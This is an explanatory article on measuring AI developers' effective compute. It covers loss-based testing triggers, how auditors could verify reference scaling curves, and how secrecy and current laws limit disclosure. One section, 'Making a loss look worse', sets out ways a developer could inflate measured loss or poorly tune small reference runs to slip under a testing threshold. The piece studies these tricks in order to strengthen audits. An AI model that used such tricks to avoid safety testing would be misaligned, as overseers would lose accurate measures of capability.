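OpenAI's loss and measured capabilities also began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them, around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The fourth, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch AI puts the ECI's growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the first year of that faster growth. When the loss started falling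 quickly in February 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index changed pace.

The indices are unlikely to have missed a large acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, and if all models sped up together, the method detected the change within two or three months. Its main fault was false alarms, which occurred in 38% of the simulations without an acceleration. A doubling in February should therefore have been visible by December.

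Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation in a note on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they wrote that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. A model answering a benchmark question can write thousands of tokens, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A company can therefore improve its benchmark scores by training a model to use long answers better, even if the base model's loss hardly changes. The researchers think the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI.

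This explanation fits the table well. Nearly all the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have come from better use of tokens, and more of the gain in 2026 would have come from better prediction. But for the index to keep rising at the same pace, gains from token use would have had to slow at about the time gains from prediction sped up. That might happen if OpenAI moved staff and chips from one kind of work to the other, but it might also be a coincidence, or the explanation might be wrong. The researchers present it as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

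Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much progress a measure based on loss misses. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. This suggests that about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in loss. He is unsure whether this applies to closed models. If it does, a company that used loss to decide when to test could see no change in loss for a year and a half, and so run no tests, while its models gained about ten ECI points.

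### What is missing from a published loss

To turn one of these losses into effective compute, an outsider would need several things that the companies have not published:

| Needed | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss | Published | Published |
| The test text | Private code | Private code |
| The floor for that text | Not published | Not published |
| The reference curve | Not published | Not published |
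| Raw training compute | Not published | Only a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most 2026 models |

To check a testing trigger, an outsider doesn't need raw compute, only the two models' losses, the floor and the exponent of the reference curve. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet claim shows how much depends on the last two. Anthropic's loss was 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The floor must be below 0.225, because the internal model has already reached that level. For the exponent, an outsider could try the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found or the Chinchilla team's 0.154, although both come from different text:

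| Assumed floor | Rise in effective compute, exponent 0.093 | Rise in effective compute, exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 0.10 | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| 0.15 | 3.5x | 2.1x |
| 0.20 | 7.3x | 3.3x |

Only one of the eight results is above 4x, and it is among the less likely ones, because a higher floor usually goes with a higher exponent when a developer fits both to the same runs. Together with the benchmark estimate of 2.0x to 3.2x, this makes Anthropic's statement look believable. But the losses took two and a half years to appear, and an outsider still has to guess the values that determine the result. If Anthropic had measured 3.8x, an outsider could not have used the same evidence to distinguish it from 4.2x.

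An outsider could try to estimate roughly how loss relates to compute at OpenAI from the names of its models. The staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said they treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number would be about tenfold. Loss fell by about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If every further tenfold increase reduced loss by the same amount, the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would correspond to about 2,400 times the compute. However, OpenAI's loss figure for GPT-4 is rounded to two decimal places, and because of that rounding alone, the result could be anywhere from about 900 to 9,000. The staff's convention may also refer to raw compute, in which case the calculation would mix up raw and effective compute.

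Publishing raw compute, as Raschka asked, would allow a simpler comparison. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have almost the same loss, so an outsider could divide GPT-4's pretraining compute by GPT-4o's to get the gain in efficiency at that level of performance, without a reference curve. This would probably understate the gain if OpenAI trained GPT-4o on more text than was efficient for its compute, as companies often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. An outsider would learn little about GPT-6.2 Astra this way, because no older model has the same loss.

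### Making a loss look worse

A company that wanted to avoid a test could try to report a higher loss, and Kaplan thinks this would be easy. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a company could change how it reduces the learning rate, add a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each change could raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. A company could also move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after it has measured the loss.

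A very small change in loss could alter the estimate of effective compute substantially. In the table above, with a floor of 0.15 and an exponent of 0.093, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss from 0.279 to 0.282 would cut the increase in effective compute from 3.5x to 2.7x. Loss can also diverge widely from ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

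A company may have good technical reasons to adopt a new training objective or learning-rate schedule, and a limit based on loss would give it another. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a higher one costs the company almost nothing. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to keep artificially low, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

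## What would an auditor need to see?

An auditor who could see a developer's private records could redo the effective compute calculation, then repeat it with other reasonable choices to see how much the result changes. The table lists each piece of evidence the auditor would need and the error that could go unnoticed without it.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
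| The dated reference recipe, with its code and settings | What is the developer comparing the new model with? | The developer switches to a stronger reference just before a test falls due |
| The reference recipe's training data | Did the reference models learn from the original text? | Newer, cleaner text makes the old recipe look better than it was |
| Every scaling run, including failed and omitted ones | Do the points on the curve represent all the runs? | Leaving out a few awkward runs changes the slope |
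| The curve-fitting method | Would another reasonable fit give the same answer? | The developer picks the floor that keeps the result under 4x |
| Logs of the new model's raw compute | How many FLOP went into the new model? | The compute multiplier is wrong |
| The test set, with proof that it stayed out of training | Does a low loss reflect skill or memory? | Memorised text inflates effective compute |
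| The tokenizer and scoring details | Did all the models face the same measurement? | A change of units looks like progress, or hides it |
| An account of later training and tools | Which gains does the figure include? | Gains from reinforcement learning drop out unnoticed |

The developer should also keep copies of the trained reference models. An auditor who had only their recorded losses could redraw the curve for the developer's own test but not for any other text.

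### Rebuilding the reference curve

An auditor can start by repeating a small run. The developer hands over the code, settings and data for a reference model of 10^20 FLOP, and the auditor retrains it. At 40% utilization this takes about 70 chip-hours on H100s, or nine hours on a server with eight of them. Suppose that changing the random seed normally changes the loss by about 0.002. If the auditor's loss differs from the developer's by 0.02, the code, settings or data are not what the developer used.

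A matching loss doesn't prove the recipe's date, because a company could put together a stronger recipe this year, label it 2024 and supply working code. The auditor would compare the files with version-control records and old backups, and search the training data for anything written after the stated date. If a 2024 dataset contains articles about events in 2026, somebody has changed it. The data needs as much attention as the code, since better data accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Patel and Han measured.

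Missing runs are easy to overlook because they are small. The auditor would compare the developer's list of experiments with the cluster's job records, which include jobs that don't appear on any chart. The curve should include completed runs with disappointing results, though runs that crashed may not belong on it. A company that wanted a low estimate would benefit from a steep reference curve, so the auditor should look hardest for omitted small runs that did unusually well and omitted large runs that did badly.

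The auditor would then refit the curve with different floors, leaving out each run in turn. A particularly useful test is to fit the curve to all but the largest run and see whether it predicts that run's result.

Magic published enough to try this on its current recipe. Its four runs had losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on private code. Magic gives the compute of the three larger runs, which ranged from 1.12 × 10^22 to 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP. It labels the smallest run "e21", presumably meaning about 10^21 FLOP. A power law with a floor, fitted to the three smaller runs, predicts a loss of 0.189 for the largest. Its actual loss was 0.194, which the curve reaches at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, little more than a third of the compute Magic used. Fitting the losses on research papers gives almost the same result.

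The explanation may be innocent. The true floor may be higher than the estimate from three points, or the largest model's settings may have been slightly off. Magic's comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro on code still holds, because Magic's run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP matched DeepSeek's loss without extrapolation. But a developer that used the three smaller runs as its reference curve and extended it tenfold would have understated effective compute by a factor of nearly three.

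### Did the old recipe get a fair chance?

Poor tuning is harder to spot than a missing run, because every record can be genuine. The best evidence of how much it matters comes from research on optimizers. Papers that propose a new optimizer usually compare it with AdamW, the version of Adam that most language-model developers have used. Many report that the new optimizer reaches the same loss with half the training.

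*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, keeping the best value of each, until no change helped. It did this on models of up to about 500 million parameters, then extrapolated the best settings to the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

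Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. A claimed twofold gain could therefore come entirely from one badly chosen setting in the baseline. Against well-tuned AdamW, no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The compute savings may be even smaller, because the researchers mainly counted tokens, and some of the newer optimizers need up to 10% more computation per step.

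Wen and colleagues' list of large claims includes *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which reported a nearly twofold speedup from giving different parts of the network different learning rates. The speedup was consistent in models of 120 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They didn't retest this method, so the gain may be real, but a reader would still need to know how well ordinary AdamW could have done with better settings.

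Poor tuning of the reference recipe inflates some of the figures a company might report but not others. If the recipe wastes half its compute at every size, the compute multiplier comes out twice as high as it should. The rise in effective compute since the last tested model stays the same, because the error affects both models equally and cancels.

Tuning errors don't cancel when they vary with the size of the run. Suppose the reference run at 10^24 FLOP is well tuned, but the one at 10^22 does no better than a well-tuned run with half the compute. A curve drawn through the two is too steep, and a true 4x rise in effective compute comes out as 3.3x. If the large run has that flaw instead, the same rise comes out as 5.1x. A company that tuned its small reference runs poorly could therefore understate the rise and skip a test without falsifying any data.

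To check for this, the auditor can count the combinations of settings the staff tried on each recipe, then give the old recipe the same tuning budget as the new one and see how much it improves. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine settings to tune in a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments.

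An auditor can't fairly compare two recipes if the settings for one were simply copied from the other. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best weight decay (a setting that keeps the network's numbers small) was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. An auditor therefore needs finished runs to compare recipes, even though measurements from partway through a run help a developer fit one recipe's curve.

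### Scoring the models

The auditor can search the training data for passages from the test set. Finding none doesn't prove that the test was left out unless the developer has handed over all the data, including anything it added in later stages. A safer check is to test both models on new text, such as code that programmers wrote after both had finished training. If the new model's lead shrinks sharply on new text of the same kind as the old test, the old test was probably in its training data.

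Fresh text also biases the comparison, because the newer model's training data will cover more of the recent software that the code uses. The auditor could offset this with older material that was never public. Magic, for example, tests on private codebases that it acquired from other startups. Even unseen text can have a familiar format. Magic extracted the text of its test documents with a different program from the one it uses for training data, because models can learn the patterns that a particular program leaves in its output.

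To check the scoring, the auditor recalculates each model's loss per byte with independent software. For OpenAI's models, that would settle the worry Mowshowitz reports about GPT-4o's tokenizer. Scoring software can also have faults. Magic scored open models with two widely used programs on two kinds of Nvidia hardware and found problems with some setups. It then had Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, verify the results on its own system. A similar fault in the scores of a developer's reference models would distort the whole curve.

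An auditor should report loss and finished performance separately, because two models with the same loss can perform very differently after later training. Magic's model, trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on code, at 0.202 bits per byte. After a short course of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. Magic presumes that its rivals used far more compute for reinforcement learning. When comparing finished performance, the auditor should give both models the same tools and the same limit on answer length.

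A finished model's performance is difficult to place on the reference curve. With about ten times the pretraining compute, Magic's largest run solved 72% of the same problems, more than double the score. The smallest reference models might solve none, which would leave the lower end of the curve blank.

The raw compute figure must include every training stage the model had gone through when it was scored. A company that scores its model after reinforcement learning but counts only pretraining compute will get too high a multiplier. The auditor can check the total by comparing the estimates from the parameter and hardware methods, and can use the job logs to see which stages those estimates include.

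### What would the reruns cost?

Magic spent about $0.5 million on its run of 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP and $4 million on the one of 1.63 × 10^24, or roughly $3 million per 10^24 FLOP. At that price, an auditor could repeat a whole series of reference runs, each ten times larger than the last, for a small fraction of the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP:

| Reference runs | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run | Approximate cost | Gap between the largest run and 10^26 |
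|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 to 10^22 | 0.01% | $30,000 | 10,000x |
| 10^20 to 10^23 | 0.1% | $300,000 | 1,000x |
| 10^20 to 10^24 | 1.1% | $3 million | 100x |
| 10^20 to 10^25 | 11% | $30 million | 10x |
| 10^20 to 10^26 | 111% | $300 million | None |

The largest run always accounts for about 90% of the cost. For the series up to 10^24 FLOP, that run would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a month. Retuning the old recipe at small sizes is much cheaper. Trying 20 combinations of settings at both 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP would cost about $65,000.

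The series that ends at 10^24 FLOP still leaves a hundredfold extrapolation. If the exponent is wrong by 10% in either direction, a point estimated at 100 times the compute of the last run could be anywhere from 66 to 167 times. One more run, at 10^25, would cut the extrapolation to tenfold, and the same error would give a range of 8 to 13 times. If the new recipe is more efficient, the extrapolation is longer than the table shows. If it is three times as efficient, the old recipe needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the curve has to extend 300-fold from 10^24.

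A full-size baseline run, which trains a model with the old recipe until it matches the new model, would remove the need to extrapolate. The auditor would no longer have to guess the floor or the exponent at that size. The run would also show whether the old recipe stays stable at that scale and has enough text. Doubts about tuning would remain, because repeating the run with 20 combinations of settings would be too expensive. The auditor would also still need to settle which test to use to decide whether the models match.

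At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, this run would cost around $900 million at Magic's prices, or $210 million at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024. It would tie up the company's chips for months and produce a model that was more expensive to train than the one it already had, and no better. The result would arrive long after the company had to decide whether to test.

A recent reference recipe is easier to verify than an old one. If the reference is the recipe behind the company's previous flagship, that model is already trained and provides a large run for the curve. In Davidson's example, the curve then has to extend only tenfold beyond the 2025 flagship. Comparing the two recipes at the 2025 size would shorten this gap, but training the extra model would take a third as much compute as the new flagship.

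### How much access is enough?

Some of these checks need only the model, while others need almost everything the company has recorded. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can see and how confident the conclusions can be. They designed the levels for safety and security claims in general. For an effective compute claim, the levels would work roughly like this:

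| Level | Relevant access | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Token probabilities from several versions of the model; written statements about training | Anything in the reference curve | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs and data; records of how the company allocates compute | Scaling runs outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models and training data; detailed logs over several years | Small hidden runs; very sophisticated fraud | Several million dollars a year |
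| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | An unfair choice of reference | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor could score the new model on fresh text if the company included a version saved before later training. At AAL-2, the auditor could also refit the curve and repeat some of the company's evaluations, which would expose careless mistakes and many cherry-picked results. But auditors at this level assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

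AAL-3 would cover nearly everything on the evidence list. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor confirming that a company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models would miss a reference run of 10^20 FLOP, which is a millionth the size of a 10^26 run. The auditor would need a much lower threshold for experiments with the reference recipe.

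In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027, if significant investment began soon. They expected AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest. So no audit could yet reliably find a deliberately hidden scaling run, but a cooperative company could already let an auditor refit its curve and repeat its small runs.

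### Three different findings

Suppose a company claims that effective compute has risen 3.3x since its last tested model. An auditor might confirm only that the company's reported losses, floor and curve give 3.3x. This takes a spreadsheet and perhaps a day's work, but the check would pass even if the company had invented the losses.

A finding that the inputs are authentic covers much more. It means that the losses belong to the named models, the recipe has the stated date and no relevant run is missing. The auditor needs logs, saved models and reruns to support this finding, and can be more confident in it at a higher assurance level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on checking developers' claims, lists the amount of compute and the provenance of training data among the things that people can verify now or soon. It also notes that devices added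 to chips to measure power and communication can't show what is happening inside the computation. Such devices could help confirm that a scaling run took place, but not which recipe it used.

The fairness of the baseline is a separate finding, and people could disagree about it even with perfect records. The assurance levels mostly describe how hard it would be to deceive the auditor, and an honest company can still choose a poor baseline. Suppose its 2024 recipe used a learning rate now known to be too low. Keeping that rate measures progress from the company's actual practice in 2024, while correcting it measures how much the newer methods contribute when both recipes have good settings. Anthropic's 2023 definition didn't specify which approach to use.

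Careful researchers also get different results from fair comparisons. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also tuned its optimizers, but it ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, which suit a handful of chips. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which suited their larger cluster. Both choices were sensible for the teams' hardware, so an auditor would have to decide which conditions were closer to the company's.

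Casper and colleagues compare estimates of compute to the "fair value" of assets in financial accounting. An accountant can inspect the deeds to a building and check the sums in its valuation, but two competent valuers may still put different prices on it.

An auditor should therefore report effective compute as a range. In an invented example, other reasonable floors give 3.1x to 3.6x, retuning the small reference runs gives 3.9x, and the auditor's own test texts give 2.9x for research papers and 4.4x for code. The audit report would put the rise between 2.9x and 4.4x and show which choice produced each number. The range isn't a statistical margin of error, because nobody can say how likely 4.4x is. A reader who thinks code is the most relevant test can use 4.4x, and one who thinks the old recipe should keep its original settings can ignore the 3.9x.

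A policy with a 4x trigger would need a rule for a range like this, such as requiring full testing whenever the upper end reaches 4x. That would give the company a reason to supply better records, because gaps in the evidence would usually widen the range. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields. If a company wouldn't release its scaling runs, the auditor could assume the lowest plausible exponent, which gives the highest rise.

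## Why do developers keep this evidence secret?

A company that refuses to show an auditor its scaling runs may still be reporting its effective compute honestly. The records of those runs describe methods that took years to find, and a rival who read them could save the same compute without doing the research.

### What a compute multiplier is worth

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that every leading AI company regularly finds such gains, which he called compute multipliers. He put many at around 1.2x, some at around 2x, and an occasional one at about 10x. He used the term more broadly than people who measure effective compute, because he included better use of the hardware. Reducing the time chips sit idle makes a training run cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP the model needs.

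A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $300 million at the price Magic reported, about $3 million per 10^24 FLOP, and a 2x multiplier would cut that to $150 million. Amodei argues that companies spend such savings on a better model. A rival who copied the multiplier would therefore mainly gain time. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a multiplier that nobody else has gives a developer a lead of about seven weeks at 1.2x, six months at 2x, and 20 months at 10x.

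Recipes have probably become more valuable since then. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP for any single training run. Several companies can afford a run of that size, so knowledge increasingly sets them apart. Anthropic gave this kind of commercial reason for its redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying they were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

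In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that some of the secrets a company wants to protect are as simple as a one-line equation, while others are more complicated. He thought the best protection was compartmentalization, or letting as few people as possible know each secret. If everyone at a company of a thousand people knew every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy too.

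An audit works against this arrangement. An auditor who collected the recipes, the data and every scaling run would know more about the company's methods than almost anyone who worked there. Blacking out parts of a document does little to protect a one-line secret, because the auditor has to see the line to check it.

### Amodei's fourfold guess

In the same essay, Amodei recalled that his team at OpenAI had put the rate of efficiency improvement at about 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper. That paper, by Hernandez and Brown, based its figure on image classification. He thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then, and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year".

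Outsiders can't check this guess, because Amodei didn't name the models, the test, the reference recipe or the size of run he meant. It also isn't clear whether the 4x includes cheaper hardware. He mentioned that the 2020 figure left out hardware, and later in the essay he treated the 4x as a fall in cost. If cheaper computing accounted for 1.3x of it, recipes improved by about 3x a year, which is the rate Anthropic later used for a normal year in its safety policy.

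Other published estimates don't settle the matter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold, but their range ran from no progress to fiftyfold, which includes all these figures and Amodei's.

Amodei used his 4x figure to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was no great surprise. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train it. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" but declined to be more exact. He compared DeepSeek's model with US models seven to ten months older and judged it about 2x worse on the scaling curve. On his trend, newer methods would cut the training cost three- to fourfold, and the lower quality would halve it again, to about an eighth of what the US models cost.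 He concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

A reader who wants to repeat the calculation has to guess Sonnet's cost. Dividing it by $6 million gives the fall in cost, and halving the result allows for the weaker model. The last column converts this gain into a yearly rate, for a gap of seven to ten months between the models:

| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fall in cost | Efficiency gain | Yearly rate |
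|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.3x | 1.7x | 1.8x to 2.4x |
| $30 million | 5.0x | 2.5x | 3.0x to 4.8x |
| $50 million | 8.3x | 4.2x | 5.5x to 11.5x |

If Sonnet cost $20 million to train, DeepSeek was below a 4x trend, as Amodei thought. At $30 million DeepSeek could have been on either side, and at $50 million it was above. Halving DeepSeek's gains because Sonnet was the better model is also a judgement, which Amodei thought generous to DeepSeek. If Sonnet was 3x better instead of 2x, the gains would be a third smaller.

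Amodei noted in a footnote that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not the number of tokens it was trained on. They can't verify either for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic has never released the model for download. He called his figure a guess and never offered it as a safety measurement, but few of the numbers quoted on this subject come from anyone better placed to know.

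### What trade-secret law protects

Trade secret law gives companies another reason to say little. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's trade secrets directive, both from 2016, information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unpublished training recipe easily meets the first condition. Confidentiality agreements, access controls and the compartmentalization Amodei described help a company meet the second.

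Trade secret protection can last indefinitely, but it ends once the secret is published. A company that posts its data filters online can't later sue a rival for using them, even if it takes the page down the next day.

The law also doesn't stop anyone from finding the same thing independently. Suppose a company reports that a certain kind of optimizer gave it a 1.5x gain. A rival can lawfully spend a month experimenting with that kind of optimizer and keep whatever it finds. It has learned from the report where to look, which may be the most expensive part of the research. A patent could stop the rival from using the method, but the company would have to publish the method to get one, and it couldn't easily check whether competitors were using it inside their data centres.

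A company would lose trade secret protection by publishing its recipe, but it can keep that protection if it shows the recipe only to people with a duty to protect it, such as an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The Supreme Court considered a similar disclosure in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might have to pay compensation if the agency disclosed them after promising to keep them confidential.

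Trade-secret law is a good argument against publishing a recipe but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator or an auditor. A regulator can usually compel a company to produce documents, whereas an auditor sees only what the contract or the law allows. Legal protection doesn't remove the practical risk of showing the recipe to either. Hackers can break into a regulator's computers, and an auditor's staff may later take jobs with a competitor. If a secret leaks, the company can sue whoever took it, but it can't undo what its rivals have learned.

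### What three laws require

Three laws on advanced AI might have required developers to disclose some of this evidence, but none requires them to report effective compute. All three use raw compute to help decide which models need closer attention.

The law journal article explains that legislators like raw compute because it is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and inspectors can verify it afterwards. But even raw compute had no agreed standard of measurement when the article appeared, and the article gives better algorithms as a reason to keep updating any threshold. A legislature that wanted to use effective compute would also have to choose a reference recipe and a test.

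**The EU's AI Act** requires the most technical detail. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep documentation that includes:

- the architecture and number of parameters
- the main design choices and training methods, with the reasons for them
- where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it
- the compute used in training, for example in FLOP, and the training time

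The developer must give this to the European Commission's AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it. A full answer would describe much of the new model's recipe, but the list doesn't include the older reference recipe or its scaling runs. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, so the Act relies on confidentiality, whereas the American laws rely on redaction. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, which is much less detailed.

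These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the duties with fines from August 2026. The Commission can request further information that it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It could conceivably ask for scaling runs on that basis, but would have to explain why a duty in the Act depended on them.

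**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require them to state a model's exact training compute, although calling a model "frontier" implies that it passed the threshold.

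A developer may redact these published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer is following its framework. If a company's framework set a trigger at 4x and the company knowingly reported 3.8x when it had measured 4.2x, it could face a penalty. An honest but debatable choice of baseline would probably be safe, because the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

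New York enacted its **RAISE Act** in December 2025 and amended it in 2026 to follow the Californian law more closely. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold and permits similar redactions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, for systemic risk | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Must developers report raw compute? | Yes, to the AI Office on request | No | No |
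| Must they report effective compute? | No | No | No |
| Protection for secrets | Officials must keep them confidential | Developers may redact them | Developers may redact them |

Anthropic now recommends lowering the compute threshold in such laws from 10^26 to 10^25, which would cover more models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold would still be measured in raw compute, so it wouldn't require anyone to disclose a multiplier.

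### The security argument

Efficiency methods help whoever has them. A group with 10,000 chips and a stolen method that gives a 3x multiplier can train a model that would otherwise take 30,000 chips, or three times as long. A stolen method is also easy to copy and can't be recalled, whereas security staff can take chips back or cut off their power.

The podcast's host asked Amodei whether a Chinese lab could compete at the frontier if it obtained an American company's blueprints or code. Amodei didn't know how quickly it could, but said this worry was one reason for Anthropic's focus on cybersecurity. He admitted that the company's defences at the time weren't sufficient against a very determined state.

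Amodei's later essay makes the danger look more limited. He expected both American and Chinese companies to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon and spend the savings on larger projects. The companies with the most chips would still be ahead, so he thought export controls on chips mattered more than ever. A stolen recipe would therefore matter most to someone who already had a large cluster.

Some people have suggested keeping less secret and monitoring the chips instead. backslashN describes one such proposal, Plan A, which was based on the idea that researchers could safely publish algorithmic progress if inspectors monitored every cluster big enough to use it. But each published improvement reduces the size of cluster needed, so the inspectors would have more and more sites to find.

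Security is a strong reason to keep code, data filters and training settings secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a statement that effective compute rose 3.3x, since nobody can use that number to train a model.

### Could sharing break competition law?

Companies that exchanged this evidence privately would face a different legal risk. Competition law in the US and the EU can prohibit rivals from sharing sensitive information if doing so weakens competition between them. A rival could use a company's current scaling curve and planned compute to estimate how good the company's next model will be. If the rival learned that it was comfortably ahead, it might delay a release or spend less on research.

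Older figures and averages collected by an independent body are generally safer to share. Agreeing on how far to train is riskier than sharing the data behind the agreement, because the companies would be promising to hold back their own products. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could adopt "individually". That wording matters legally because competition law is much more lenient about decisions a company makes alone. oaoage reports that Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and Anthropic's lawyers will presumably care a good deal about which data it shares and how recent they are.

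None of this explains why a company would refuse an auditor. An auditor who works with one developer and passes nothing to the others doesn't create an exchange between competitors. A company that publishes its own historical results also runs little risk, unless it uses them to signal its plans.

### Is the secrecy excessive?

After OpenAI released its loss figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to do the same. He didn't mind if the numbers weren't comparable between companies at first, because he cared most about how loss changed from one model to the next within a company. If Anthropic thought loss was a poor measure, he wanted it to explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing the data and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

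Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already regretted Anthropic's redactions to METR's report earlier that month. People who want to know how fast AI is improving need the same evidence that a competitor does, so a company that withholds it from competitors also leaves the public worse informed.

Developers can also keep material secret after the reason for secrecy is gone. In the 2023 interview, Amodei mentioned an old document of his about why larger models work better. He had shown it to only a few people and still hadn't published it, although he didn't think anyone would learn anything new from it. He then listed most of its main points on the podcast. A company that keeps everything secret by default will withhold a lot of material like this, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the secrets that matter.

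OpenAI and Anthropic have since become more open, accepting some competitive disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "took some consideration", because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan, who noted that labs rarely share such data, published Anthropic's curve in response. McCandlish acknowledged that revealing the ceiling on training compute was also a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep quiet about.

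Both companies also had something to gain. OpenAI was proposing loss as a common measure and needed to show that it was willing to go first. Anthropic's figures supported its case against relying on loss alone and advertised how efficiently it trains. But publishing also carried a risk, because each company included models it hadn't yet released, and rivals could use that information to plan their own launches.

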